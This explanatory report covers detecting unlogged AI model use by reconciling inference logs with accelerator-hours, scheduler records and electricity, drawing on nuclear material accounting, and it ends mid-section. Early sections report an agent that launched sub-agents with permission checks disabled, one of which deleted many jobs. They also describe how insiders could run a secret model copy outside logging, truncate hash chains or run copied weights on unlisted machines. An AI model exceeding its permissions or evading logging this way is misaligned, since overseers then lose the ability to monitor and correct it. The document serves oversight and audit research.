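# Reconciling compute and energy use with inference logs to find hidden AI model use

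## Why an inference log cannot prove that it is complete

An inference log is a file in which a company records the use of an AI model. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and the software that serves the model adds an entry to the log each time it answers a request. Security staff, auditors and regulators rely on these logs to find out who used a model and for what. Reconciliation compares the log with other records of the same machines, such as the hours they ran and the electricity they used, to find model use missing from the log.

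Suppose that three or four engineers at an AI company have administrator rights on its computing cluster. Staff normally use the company's newest, unreleased model through an internal service that logs every request. The engineers start a second copy of the model on some of the company's accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the computing) and send their requests directly to that copy, so the requests are not logged. When the security team checks the log at the end of the month, every entry is accurate and unaltered, but several weeks of the engineers' model use are missing.

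AI use has already gone unlogged through carelessness, a milder case than deliberate concealment. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent (a model that acts through software tools) an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the incident only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of internal agents and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards,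 but those controls may do little to stop an administrator who wants no record.

### What tamper-evidence protects

A typical log entry contains the time, the account, the model version, the input and output (or fingerprints of them) and the number of tokens. Tokens are the units of text a model reads or writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Entries for agents have more fields. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance calls for, including the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it accessed, the operation and a tamper-evident timestamp.

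"Tamper-evident" usually means a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and it changes if the data change. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the i-th entry, H the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But cut off the last ten entries and what remains is a perfectly good, shorter chain.

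Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, deliberately produced this failure. The system under test approves or refuses the actions of AI agents and writes each decision to a hash chain. Shaw set its database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, then crashed it in five runs. Every run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, yet every chain still verified. With the safe setting, the system lost no decisions in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. The faults were accidental and involved no adversary, so the tests provide no evidence about concealment. They are more useful here for their detection method, in which a checker compared the chain with the clients' own list of the decisions they had received.

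A company can guard against a shortened chain by giving an outsider the latest hash every hour or so. It can also number the entries so that a dropped one leaves a gap. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, places a "witness" program at each of five points, including every call to a model, and each witness numbers its own entries. This only works on channels that have a witness, and *HANSARD* lists channels without one as a remaining assumption. The engineers' second copy of the model has no witness, so using it leaves no gap in the numbering.

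Financial auditors have long kept these two properties apart. They test *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) separately from *completeness* (every event is in the record). Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow the distinction and prove that an audited party's own records can never establish that all its actions met a policy. The same reasoning covers the plainer claim that the log lists every action, and it is short:

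1. The audited party writes the log. It may leave actions out but does not invent any.
2. Take any log that passes its checks, and two histories that could lie behind it. In one, the log lists everything. In the other there was one more action, which the party left out.
3. The log is identical in both, and so are its signatures, its hash chain and any copy of its hashes that an outsider holds.
4. A rule that reads only the log must therefore return the same verdict in both. "Complete" would be wrong in one of them and "incomplete" in the other, so a rule that never errs has to answer "undecidable".

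A record that the audited party does not write would help, but better cryptography would not, because step 3 already assumes that the cryptography is perfect. Zhao and colleagues cite a test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over an agent program's log of itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) outlines a scheme that comes close to making logging unavoidable. The inference server hashes every input, output and model it loads and checks that the hashes appear in a ledger. According to the paper, an attacker who can get outputs out of the data centre unlogged evades the whole scheme. The scheme also would not detect use by the engineers in the example, because they do not use the server. The company would have to show that none of its accelerators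 can run the model except under that server, and the log provides no evidence of what the accelerators can run.

### Four records and one subtraction

The engineers' route produces no second list of requests that a checker could compare with the log. It still uses chips, time and electricity, whether or not anyone records it. This leaves four records worth comparing.

| Record | What it measures | Who normally controls it |
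|---|---|---|
| Inference log | Requests, outputs and tokens that passed through the logging service | The team that runs the service |
| Scheduler record | Which job held which accelerators, when and for whom | The cluster's administrators |
| Accelerator-hours | Hours for which chips were available, or hours for which they were in use | The cloud provider, or the company's own infrastructure team |
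| Electricity | Energy that a server, a rack or the whole building drew | The data-centre operator and, at the edge of the site, the utility |

An accelerator-hour is one chip for one hour. It matters whether a figure counts hours reserved or hours used, because a reserved chip can sit idle all night.

Much of this data already exists. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed several providers. They found that providers record hardware hours for billing, and power and network figures to keep their clusters healthy. Some also record utilisation, the fraction of a chip's capacity in use. Providers generally do not see their customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues judge the billing hours "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter, which makes them suitable as a second record. But that judgement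 depends on the customer and the provider being different parties. When a company owns its data centre, it is its own provider, and the engineers in the example may well be able to edit the scheduler record.

The idea in one line: measured use minus explained use leaves a residual. Written out,

R = M − (D + I + L)

where M is the measured use over some period and D is declared work, meaning all the computing that the people running the machines say they did, with logged inference, training, tests and experiments in it. I is idle time and L is known losses such as crashed jobs. Take an invented cluster of 1,000 accelerators over one day, so that M is 24,000 available accelerator-hours. Logged inference explains 14,000 of them, declared training and tests 7,000, idle time 2,400 and crashed jobs 200. R is then 400 accelerator-hours, or about 17 chips running round the clock. Nuclear inspectors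 compute a similar difference for uranium and plutonium and call it material unaccounted for.

Those 400 hours might have gone to a secret copy of the model, or they might only reflect estimation error, since every term on the right-hand side is partly an estimate and the errors alone will keep R away from zero. In this respect, the residual is weaker evidence than the independent records in Zhao and colleagues' argument. In their hypothetical example, a mail gateway shows four emails where the agent's log has three, so the auditor can point to the fourth. A residual has no sender, sending time or content. At best, it sets an upper limit on how much can be missing.

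The records also differ in what unlogged work they can reveal. If the work runs as its own job, the scheduler record will contain a job that matches no declaration. If it shares accelerators with a declared job, the scheduler record and the allocated chip hours stay the same, so only utilisation and electricity data could reveal it.

### Who hides, and from whom

The operator is whoever runs the accelerators and could hide their use, and the verifier is whoever checks the records. Three quite different situations fit this description.

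In the *insider* setting, a few people hide AI use from their own company, and the verifier is its board or security team. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this deserves attention. People who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do the helpers' work would remove that check, and the paper counts exclusive access to such systems by a small group among the main risks. This argument is about what could happen, and no recorded case supports it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites the paper for the worry that lab insiders could misuse highly capable internal systems without outside oversight.

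The conditions for exclusive access to a model are ordinary. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking-related abilities, internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Staff also have looser access than customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that customers get metered and logged interfaces, while staff can change a model's instructions and connect it to other tools.

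In the *company* setting the whole firm is the operator, and it hides from an auditor or a government. Here the log itself is often the subject of the claim: Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that developers report whether they log all interactions with internal models. Some proposals go on to compare records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a cloud provider works out each customer's computing as

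peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators,

adds up the jobs and checks the sum against the accelerator-hours it billed. The purpose is to enforce limits on certain customers. The provider does the sums from its own records, so the check is worth most where the provider has nothing to hide.

In the *treaty* setting, one state hides its AI activity from another. Most of the published work addresses this setting, and most of that work looks for secret training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check that known data centres are not carrying out a large training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) compares the innocent hypothesis that a facility is running its declared inference with the guilty hypothesis that it has replaced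 inference with training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fits a statistical model to the current a chip draws while idle or doing inference. The model then flags at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training.

These results need to be adapted before they can be applied to an inference log. A detector that treats inference as the permitted activity would probably miss the engineers' second copy, because that copy is also running inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only cases where thousands of chips are used for several months, and a handful of insiders may need far fewer. But a company checking its own staff can install any meters it likes and read its own code and data, while a treaty inspector has to work around the other side's secrets. Research that doesn't classify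 the hidden computing is the easiest to adapt. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, a verifier checks whether readings from a trusted power meter are consistent with the declared amount of computing.

### Compute accounting, and the machines it leaves out

This sort of bookkeeping is usually called "compute accounting", where "compute" means computing power. Heim and colleagues defined the term in 2024 as measurements and techniques for estimating how much computing a customer consumes on a given cluster. They wanted such estimates mainly so that governments could tell when a customer had passed a reporting threshold, which doesn't require comparing the total with declared uses. Baker and colleagues, who trace earlier uses of the term to Brundage and colleagues (2020) and Jackson and colleagues (2022), added that comparison by having the verifier measure the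 total and then check that declared uses account for a high fraction of it, ideally all.

Scher and Thiergart want a data centre to be able to show that it has too few unaccounted chip-hours for a violation. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks it. To rule out a large training run, a fairly large number of chip-hours can remain unaccounted for, because such a run needs an enormous number of them. Harmful inference has no such natural minimum. Scher and Thiergart call inference difficult to monitor because all of it has to be known.

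Baker and colleagues also distinguish between two goals, accounting for the use of data centres the verifier knows about and making sure there are no hidden data centres or clusters. A balance like the one above helps only with the first, because M contains only machines that somebody has listed and metered. If the engineers copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran them on unlisted machines elsewhere, every figure in the company's balance would still be correct, and this computing would add nothing to the residual.

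Finding unlisted machines takes other methods. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks for them in the electricity consumption of a whole national grid, and assumes that inspectors are already monitoring the declared data centres. Its goal, which it calls "completeness", is to account for every chip, whereas a complete log accounts for every use. The two goals interact because a small violation on known machines and another on hidden ones could add up to a large one, as Baker and colleagues point out in a footnote. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each at half the overall limit.

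## How nuclear safeguards account for missing material

Nuclear inspectors have worked with unexplained residuals for about half a century, and much of their statistical methodology also applies to computing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines most of the terms below. Accounting is hardest at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or a powder, because it can't be counted as separate items.

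### The material balance

An inspector starts by drawing a boundary. Inside it lies the *material balance area*, which can be a whole plant or part of one, provided that people can measure whatever crosses the boundary and whatever is inside. The *material balance period* is the time between two stocktakings, usually a year. The sum then goes like this:

1. Measure the opening stock, PB.
2. Add the receipts, X, meaning everything that increased the stock.
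3. Subtract the shipments, Y, meaning everything that reduced it. Measured waste and radioactive decay belong here too. The result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there.
4. Measure the closing stock, PE, and subtract it from the book inventory.

What remains is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 570 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 600 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg.

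In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other figure means something has gone wrong. A reprocessing plant, by contrast, dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, so its staff have to calculate the amount from volumes, weights and laboratory samples. Each of these is slightly off, so MUF is almost never zero and can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or leaves in waste that is hard to measure, which raises MUF even when nothing has been stolen.

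### Random errors and calibration errors

The standard error, σ, is the typical size of the MUF that measurement error alone produces. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add:

σ² = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

The term with the largest measurement error therefore accounts for most of the combined error. For example, an error of 20 kg in the receipts and one of 5 kg in the closing stock combine to 20.6 kg.

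Each term is itself the sum of many measurements, and here the kind of error matters a great deal. A *random* error changes from one measurement to the next, sometimes high and sometimes low. A *calibration* error, which the IAEA calls systematic, stays the same: a scale that reads 0.3% heavy does so for every batch. For n batches of m kg each, with a relative random error r and a relative calibration error s, the total has

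σ² = n(mr)² + (nms)²

The part of σ from random error grows with the square root of the number of batches, while the part from calibration error grows in proportion to the number of batches. Over a year, the calibration part is usually much larger.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the errors that an ordinary plant laboratory should be able to achieve. The table gives the values for the tank in which a large, newly built reprocessing plant measures incoming plutonium, using the better of the listed laboratory methods. The last row combines the errors by adding their squares.

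| Measurement | Random error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of solution in the tank | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Density of the solution | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Taking the sample | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium content of the sample | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Combined | 0.37% | 0.30% |

If the 8,000 kg arrives in 100 batches of 80 kg, the random errors come to about 3 kg over the year and the calibration errors to about 24 kg. Repeating every measurement four times would halve the random error but leave the calibration error unchanged. A laboratory can reduce calibration error only by measuring a reference standard of known content and correcting for the difference, and some unknown bias remains even then. σ does not include mistakes such as a mistyped weight.

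### The smallest loss the test can find

Suppose inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of the years in which nobody has taken anything. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 5% of honest MUFs exceed 1.645σ, so the inspectors set their alarm there. Now someone removes L kg. MUF scatters just as widely as before, but around L instead of zero. For the alarm to go off in 95% of such cases, L has to lie another 1.645σ above the alarm level:

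L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A smaller loss can still set off the alarm, only less reliably. A loss of exactly 1.645σ does so half the time.

The IAEA once planned its work around the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives this loss as E = 3.29δA, where A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings and δ is the relative error of the balance.

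Whether E is good enough depends on what amount of plutonium matters. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. *Detection probability* is the chance that inspectors notice an event such as the diversion of one significant quantity. The 95% used above is one possible value.

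The IAEA also has a time goal for detecting losses. According to its glossary, turning plutonium metal into finished bomb components takes seven to ten days, and starting from pure plutonium compounds takes one to three weeks. Lyman reports that the corresponding goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, though the IAEA may allow longer in states where it has found no undeclared activity. Closing the material balance once a year is too infrequent to meet the one-month goal, however small σ is.

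### A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year

For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA glossary gives an expected error of 1% of the material in the balance. At 8 tonnes a year, the standard deviation σ is 80 kg. The alarm threshold is about 132 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 3.29σ, or about 263 kg, which equals 33 significant quantities.

A loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) shifts MUF by only a tenth of σ, which raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. An annual balance can therefore barely distinguish this loss from no loss. The glossary suggests a false-alarm rate lower than 5%, typically around 1%, because every alarm requires an investigation. At 1%, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg.

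The 1% figure is old, however. The IAEA writes in its target values that it set these balance errors in the 1970s to reflect what operators could achieve then, and has not revised them. The table above allows a rough check. Calibration errors on the incoming plutonium came to 24 kg. Weighing and analysing the product, plutonium oxide, adds a calibration error of about 0.15%, or 12 kg. Combining these with the small random error gives a σ of about 27 kg and a detectable loss of about 90 kg, or 11 significant quantities.

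That figure is optimistic because it leaves out the plutonium in waste, pipes and half-finished batches, which plants measure much less accurately. For highly radioactive liquid waste, the target values for sampling alone are a 5% random error and a 5% calibration error. A good modern plant probably falls between 90 and 260 kg. Even at the low end of that range, an annual balance cannot meet the goal of 8 kg.

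### Discrepancies at Tokai and Sellafield

Lyman describes several cases in which MUF, or something close to it, grew large and stayed unexplained for years.

One was a plant at Tokai in Japan that made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operator noticed that a lot of powder was sticking inside the equipment. It built a system to measure this residue in place, but the system's error was about 15%. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was stuck powder, 15% of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that a significant quantity was missing. It asked the operator to cut open the gloveboxes (the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium) and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning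 out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

In January 2003 Japan admitted that the reprocessing plant on the same site had, since 1977, measured 206 kg less plutonium than was estimated to be in the fuel sent to it, a shortfall of nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman does not allege a diversion but asks how anyone could know these figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in casings and waste. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners". If nobody verifies them, a dishonest operator can adjust the waste and decay figures to bring MUF to any value it likes.

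Sellafield in Britain has had both a MUF that looked harmless and a real loss. In February 2005 an audit there reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg, or 3.7 significant quantities. The operator, BNFL, said the figure did not mean any material had left, and called the measurement system at Thorp, its large reprocessing plant, the most advanced in the world. Taken alone, the reply was reasonable, since 29.6 kg would be well under half of σ at the 8-tonne plant above.

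But Thorp had been leaking for months. A pipe feeding one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material had failed, and 83.4 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium had escaped. Because the solution escaped before reaching the tank, the plant measured less material than it should have received. The accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to establish the cause. They still noticed the problem before it was detected by the plant's safety instruments, several of which were not working. The loss amounted to 24 significant quantities, and the accounts revealed it far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

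A suspicious gap in the fuel plant's accounts turned out to be mostly plutonium dust. At Thorp, a real loss went unnoticed while the operator was defending its accounts. Both cases were resolved by physically checking the plutonium.

### Miller's criticism and the replies

In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT argued generally against relying on material accounting at large plants. According to Lyman, Miller assumed a 1% error and annual stocktaking at the plant then planned for Rokkasho, Japan, and calculated that a loss would have to reach 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, to be detected reliably. He thought it fair to hold the IAEA to its own detection goals, partly because strict goals would also push national authorities to guard against theft by insiders.

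In practice, the IAEA had been using a looser standard, based on what its measurements could detect. By 1991 it had removed that standard from its criteria. Some people thought the change tightened the rules, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

Others have reached similar conclusions. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding Against The Spread*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that enough material for a weapon could leave federal reprocessing plants and go undetected for a long time. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) argues that enough for many bombs could be removed undetected. The Project wants to stop the spread of reprocessing, and Lyman works for an advocacy group, so neither is neutral. But their central calculation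 uses the IAEA's own figures, so people who don't share their politics can repeat it. Lyman's claim that measurement had barely improved since 1990 is weaker. His main evidence is that the IAEA had not revised its official 1% figure, which proves little about whether measurement itself had improved.

The main technical reply is *near-real-time accountancy*, which means closing the balance every week or so instead of every year. At 160 kg a week, a 1% error is 1.6 kg and the detectable loss is 5.3 kg, which is below one significant quantity. Miller himself showed that weekly stocktaking would be enough to catch someone who took 8 kg all at once. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning the equipment, so the plant has to estimate its stock while it is running. The errors in that estimate go into every weekly balance.

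Engineers tested near-real-time accounting on real equipment at the Barnwell plant in South Carolina. Ehinger and Ellis describe a computerised accounting system that ran during test operations there. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant*, by Cobb, Dayem and Baker, reports experiments in which the plant ran two of its plutonium purification stages continuously for a week at a time while software searched the data for diversions. The solutions contained uranium instead of plutonium. Thorp is a less encouraging precedent. BNFL and European inspectors had declared near-real-time accounting "fully operational" there in 2001, but after the leak BNFL said that its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time.

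Frequent balances help less against slow theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over 50 weeks removes 160 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly σ, and no single balance will reveal the loss. Inspectors can add up the weekly balances, but the uncertainty in the total depends on the kind of error. If the weekly errors were random and independent, σ for the year would be 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kg, and the detectable loss about 37 kg. If they all came from one faulty calibration, σ would be 80 kg again, and weekly balances would not improve detection of slow theft. Insiders are well placed to steal slowly, and Kikuchi (2017) argues in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* that plants should build a quantitative and timely test for such theft into their accounts.

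Another response is to use smaller balance areas. According to the IAEA glossary, the size of an area should depend on how accurately its balance can be closed. Smaller areas show where a loss occurred and keep poorly measured scrap from adding uncertainty to the other balances. They reduce the throughput of each balance only if the plant has parallel production lines. If the areas are in sequence on a single line, all 8 tonnes still pass through each one.

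Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which do not measure plutonium. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors can count the container as an item without measuring its contents again. Cameras cover exit routes that have no meter. These measures are probably the best reply to Miller, because a thief has to carry the plutonium out past some safeguard, regardless of the statistics. However, seals do not work on liquid moving through a running plant, and a state that controls the building can try to tamper with both seals and cameras.

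Lyman would also accept more false alarms, as people do at airports. This would help much less than reducing σ. If inspectors accepted a false alarm in one out of five years in which no material was diverted, the detectable loss at the 8-tonne plant would fall only from 263 kg to about 199 kg.

Rokkasho was meant to combine the best of these methods, but as of 2005 Lyman had seen no report claiming that it met the detection goals. The designers of its safeguards called "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. Lyman worries that safeguards are most needed where inspectors cannot expect such cooperation.

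### From plutonium to accelerator-hours

The balance for a computing cluster, R = M − (D + I + L), is the MUF equation without the opening and closing stocks. The 3.29σ test applies to it unchanged, as long as the errors are roughly normal and someone has estimated σ honestly. Calibration errors are as troublesome here as in nuclear accounting. In the invented cluster of 1,000 accelerators, logged inference accounted for 14,000 accelerator-hours a day. If the company's formula for converting tokens to hours gives a result 2% too high, it attributes 280 hours a day to logged work that never used them, and a longer log will not average out the error. Idle time and crashed jobs can serve as MUF tuners, since an operator can enlarge either figure to absorb a residual if nobody else checks them.

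Unlike nuclear material, compute use cannot be measured again later. Plutonium persists, so the operator at Tokai could open the gloveboxes years later and weigh what was inside. Plutonium that a plant does not use this week is still there at the next stocktaking, but an hour of accelerator time is gone whether the chip spent it idle or on secret work. If an administrator recorded that a chip was idle last Tuesday, inspecting the chip today will not show whether that is true, so any check depends on records made at the time. The closest equivalent to a second weighing is to run logged work again and compare the results, which tests only the work that somebody logged.

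The lack of a stock also removes some of the nuclear inspectors' worst problems. No powder collects in pipes, and a cluster doesn't have to stop for a week to close its balance. With automatic meters, a verifier could close it every minute. Accelerators can be counted individually, like sealed fuel assemblies, so a count of the chips gives a nearly exact number of available hours. Racks of chips work side by side, so using smaller balance areas reduces the amount in each balance. Most of the error is instead in the estimate of what the declared work should have used. The number of tokens from an accelerator-hour depends on the model, the chip and the software, so accelerator-hours are not a uniform measure across sites the way kilograms of plutonium are.

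Nuclear inspectors also know from physics roughly how much missing material would be enough for a bomb, while nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for inference. Inspectors have some time to respond, too, because a thief needs days or weeks to make a weapon from plutonium, and an alarm in that period could still prevent the bomb. By contrast, a hidden model's output can be used as soon as the model produces it.

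## Matching accelerator-hours and scheduler records to logged tokens

Accelerator-hours are the simplest unit for a computing balance. Over any period,

accelerators installed × hours = logged inference + training and experiments + evaluations + idle time + failures + residual

This is the earlier balance with declared work split into three parts. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are a separate term because they are mostly inference but often run outside the logged service. In the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators, the 7,000 daily hours of training and tests might divide into 6,200 for training and experiments and 800 for evaluations, with the residual still at 400 hours.

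| Term | Where the figure comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installed accelerator-hours | A count of the chips, checked against purchase records | Misses chips that nobody listed |
| Logged inference | Tokens in the log, divided by the tokens a chip handles per hour | The rate varies enormously |
| Training and experiments | Scheduler record and the job owners' descriptions | A job's label does not show what it ran |
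| Evaluations | Scheduler record and stored test results | Many tests run inside other jobs |
| Idle time | Activity counters on the chips | The operator's own software usually reads them |
| Failures | The status with which each job ended | The status gives no information about earlier work |

Heim and colleagues distinguish a *theoretical* compute budget, which is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the time a customer has them, from an *empirical* one. The empirical budget is measured, for example by on-chip counters that tally the instructions carried out. The left side of the balance is theoretical, and the right side should be empirical wherever possible. Cloud bills can confirm the left side, but their detail depends on the contract. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or hour and for reserved ones by the day or month. If a company reserves its whole cluster for months,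 the bill doesn't show what the chips did on a particular night.

### Installed, allocated and busy

An accelerator is *installed* if it is in the building and works, *allocated* if the scheduler has assigned it to a job, and *busy* if it is computing. If the engineers run the secret second copy of the model outside the scheduler, some accelerators will be busy while the scheduler record shows them as free. A copy run inside a declared job leaves no such mismatch, so the verifier has to work out how many accelerator-hours that job should have needed.

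In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between allocated and active GPU time on a university AI cluster. For 31 days they recorded the activity of 756 GPUs every second and matched each reading to the scheduler record by time and GPU. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of their allocated time. For another 15% a program was loaded but almost inactive, often because it was waiting for data, and for 24% no program was loaded. The 15% is probably an underestimate, because they ignored pauses shorter than five seconds.

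A reconciliation needs almost the same matching. The recording took less than 0.05% of each server's processor capacity and only 20–100 MB of storage per server per day. However, Lei and colleagues discarded readings that they could not reliably attribute to a job, and they let users opt out. That is reasonable in a study of wasted energy, but a verifier would need to keep the discarded readings, because a busy chip without a job is the clearest sign of unlogged use that these records can provide.

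Idle time varies so much between clusters that no standard allowance would be safe. *DeepShare* (2026) cites production studies with overall GPU utilisation of 25% to 52%, and reports 19.8% over one week on a university cluster of 219 GPUs. On another university cluster, half of all jobs used less than 5% of the GPU's compute units on average, according to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that GPUs reserved for interactive research sessions sat idle more than 81% of the time.

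At the other extreme, *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single organisation uses to develop language models. Its jobs on 17 to 32 nodes (servers, usually with eight accelerators each) had a median utilisation of 98.4%. These works measure utilisation differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A large AI company's big training runs probably resemble the SAKURAONE jobs, while its researchers' small experiments may be closer to the university figures.

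A chip can sit idle for days for ordinary reasons. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which whole GPUs went unused because they were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors or were reserved. A verifier therefore has to measure each chip's idle time rather than accept a round percentage.

Failed and cancelled jobs raise a similar problem. On the SAKURAONE cluster, 16.9% of jobs failed, but they accounted for only 0.3% of the GPU time that jobs occupied, presumably because most of them crashed early. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5%. Many of these were probably long training runs that people stopped once they had what they wanted. A verifier who counted every cancelled job as a loss would dismiss almost three quarters of the occupied time without checking what the chips had done. It would be better to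 treat cancelled jobs like any others and count as lost only the work that someone had to repeat.

### How tokens become hours

A model handles a request in two phases. In *prefill* it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In *decode* it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with stored results for all the earlier text. The fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip writes far fewer tokens per second than it reads. The expected time is

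hours = (input tokens ÷ reading rate) + (output tokens ÷ writing rate)

with both rates in tokens per hour. The log supplies the token counts, but the rates depend on how the company serves the model.

*Batch size*, the number of requests that the chips process together, strongly affects how many tokens they produce per hour. A larger batch produces more because one fetch of the weights serves every request in it, but each user's answer arrives more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that each Nvidia H200 GPU running R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produces 982 tokens per second when each user receives 50 per second. vLLM, an open-source project that makes serving software, reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for DeepSeek's model under production-like conditions.

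Accelerator-hours per token also depend on the model's size. A standard estimate, which *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses, is 2N arithmetic operations per token for a model with N parameters (its individual weights). DeepSeek's models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active per token, which comes to about 74 billion operations per token. But different tokens use different parameters, so the chips must load nearly all of them to process a large batch. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that such models therefore need many more simultaneous users to run economically. A copy with a handful of users, like the engineers' secret one, would probably take many more accelerator-hours per token than the public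 service does.

Long contexts slow decode because the stored results, called the *key-value cache*, grow with the text, and the chip reads the whole cache for every new token. The cache can also save time when a new prompt begins with text the service has already processed, such as a long set of standard instructions, because the service can load the saved results and skip that part of prefill. If the log doesn't mark these cached tokens, the work will appear to have needed much more compute than it did.

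*Speculative decoding* also changes the conversion between accelerator-hours and tokens. A method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those it accepts. The log shows the same number of output tokens, but producing them takes less time. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model's earlier answers to the same prompts as guesses during training, because 75% to 95% of the tokens were reusable. Their system ran up to 2.6 times faster than existing ones, though part of that gain came from better scheduling.

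Throughput also depends on the chip. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second per node on the H20, which has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of the H800 that DeepSeek uses. DeepSeek reports 14,800 per node, so the H20 node produces more than a third as many tokens despite its slower chips. That is plausible because decoding depends more on memory than on arithmetic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports a 2.7-fold gain in decoding throughput on the newer GB200.

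Two H100 results show how much these factors together can change the rate. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives 22,300 output tokens per second per node, with twelve nodes working together. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74.2 per chip, or about 594 per eight-chip node. The table gives all rates per eight-chip node.

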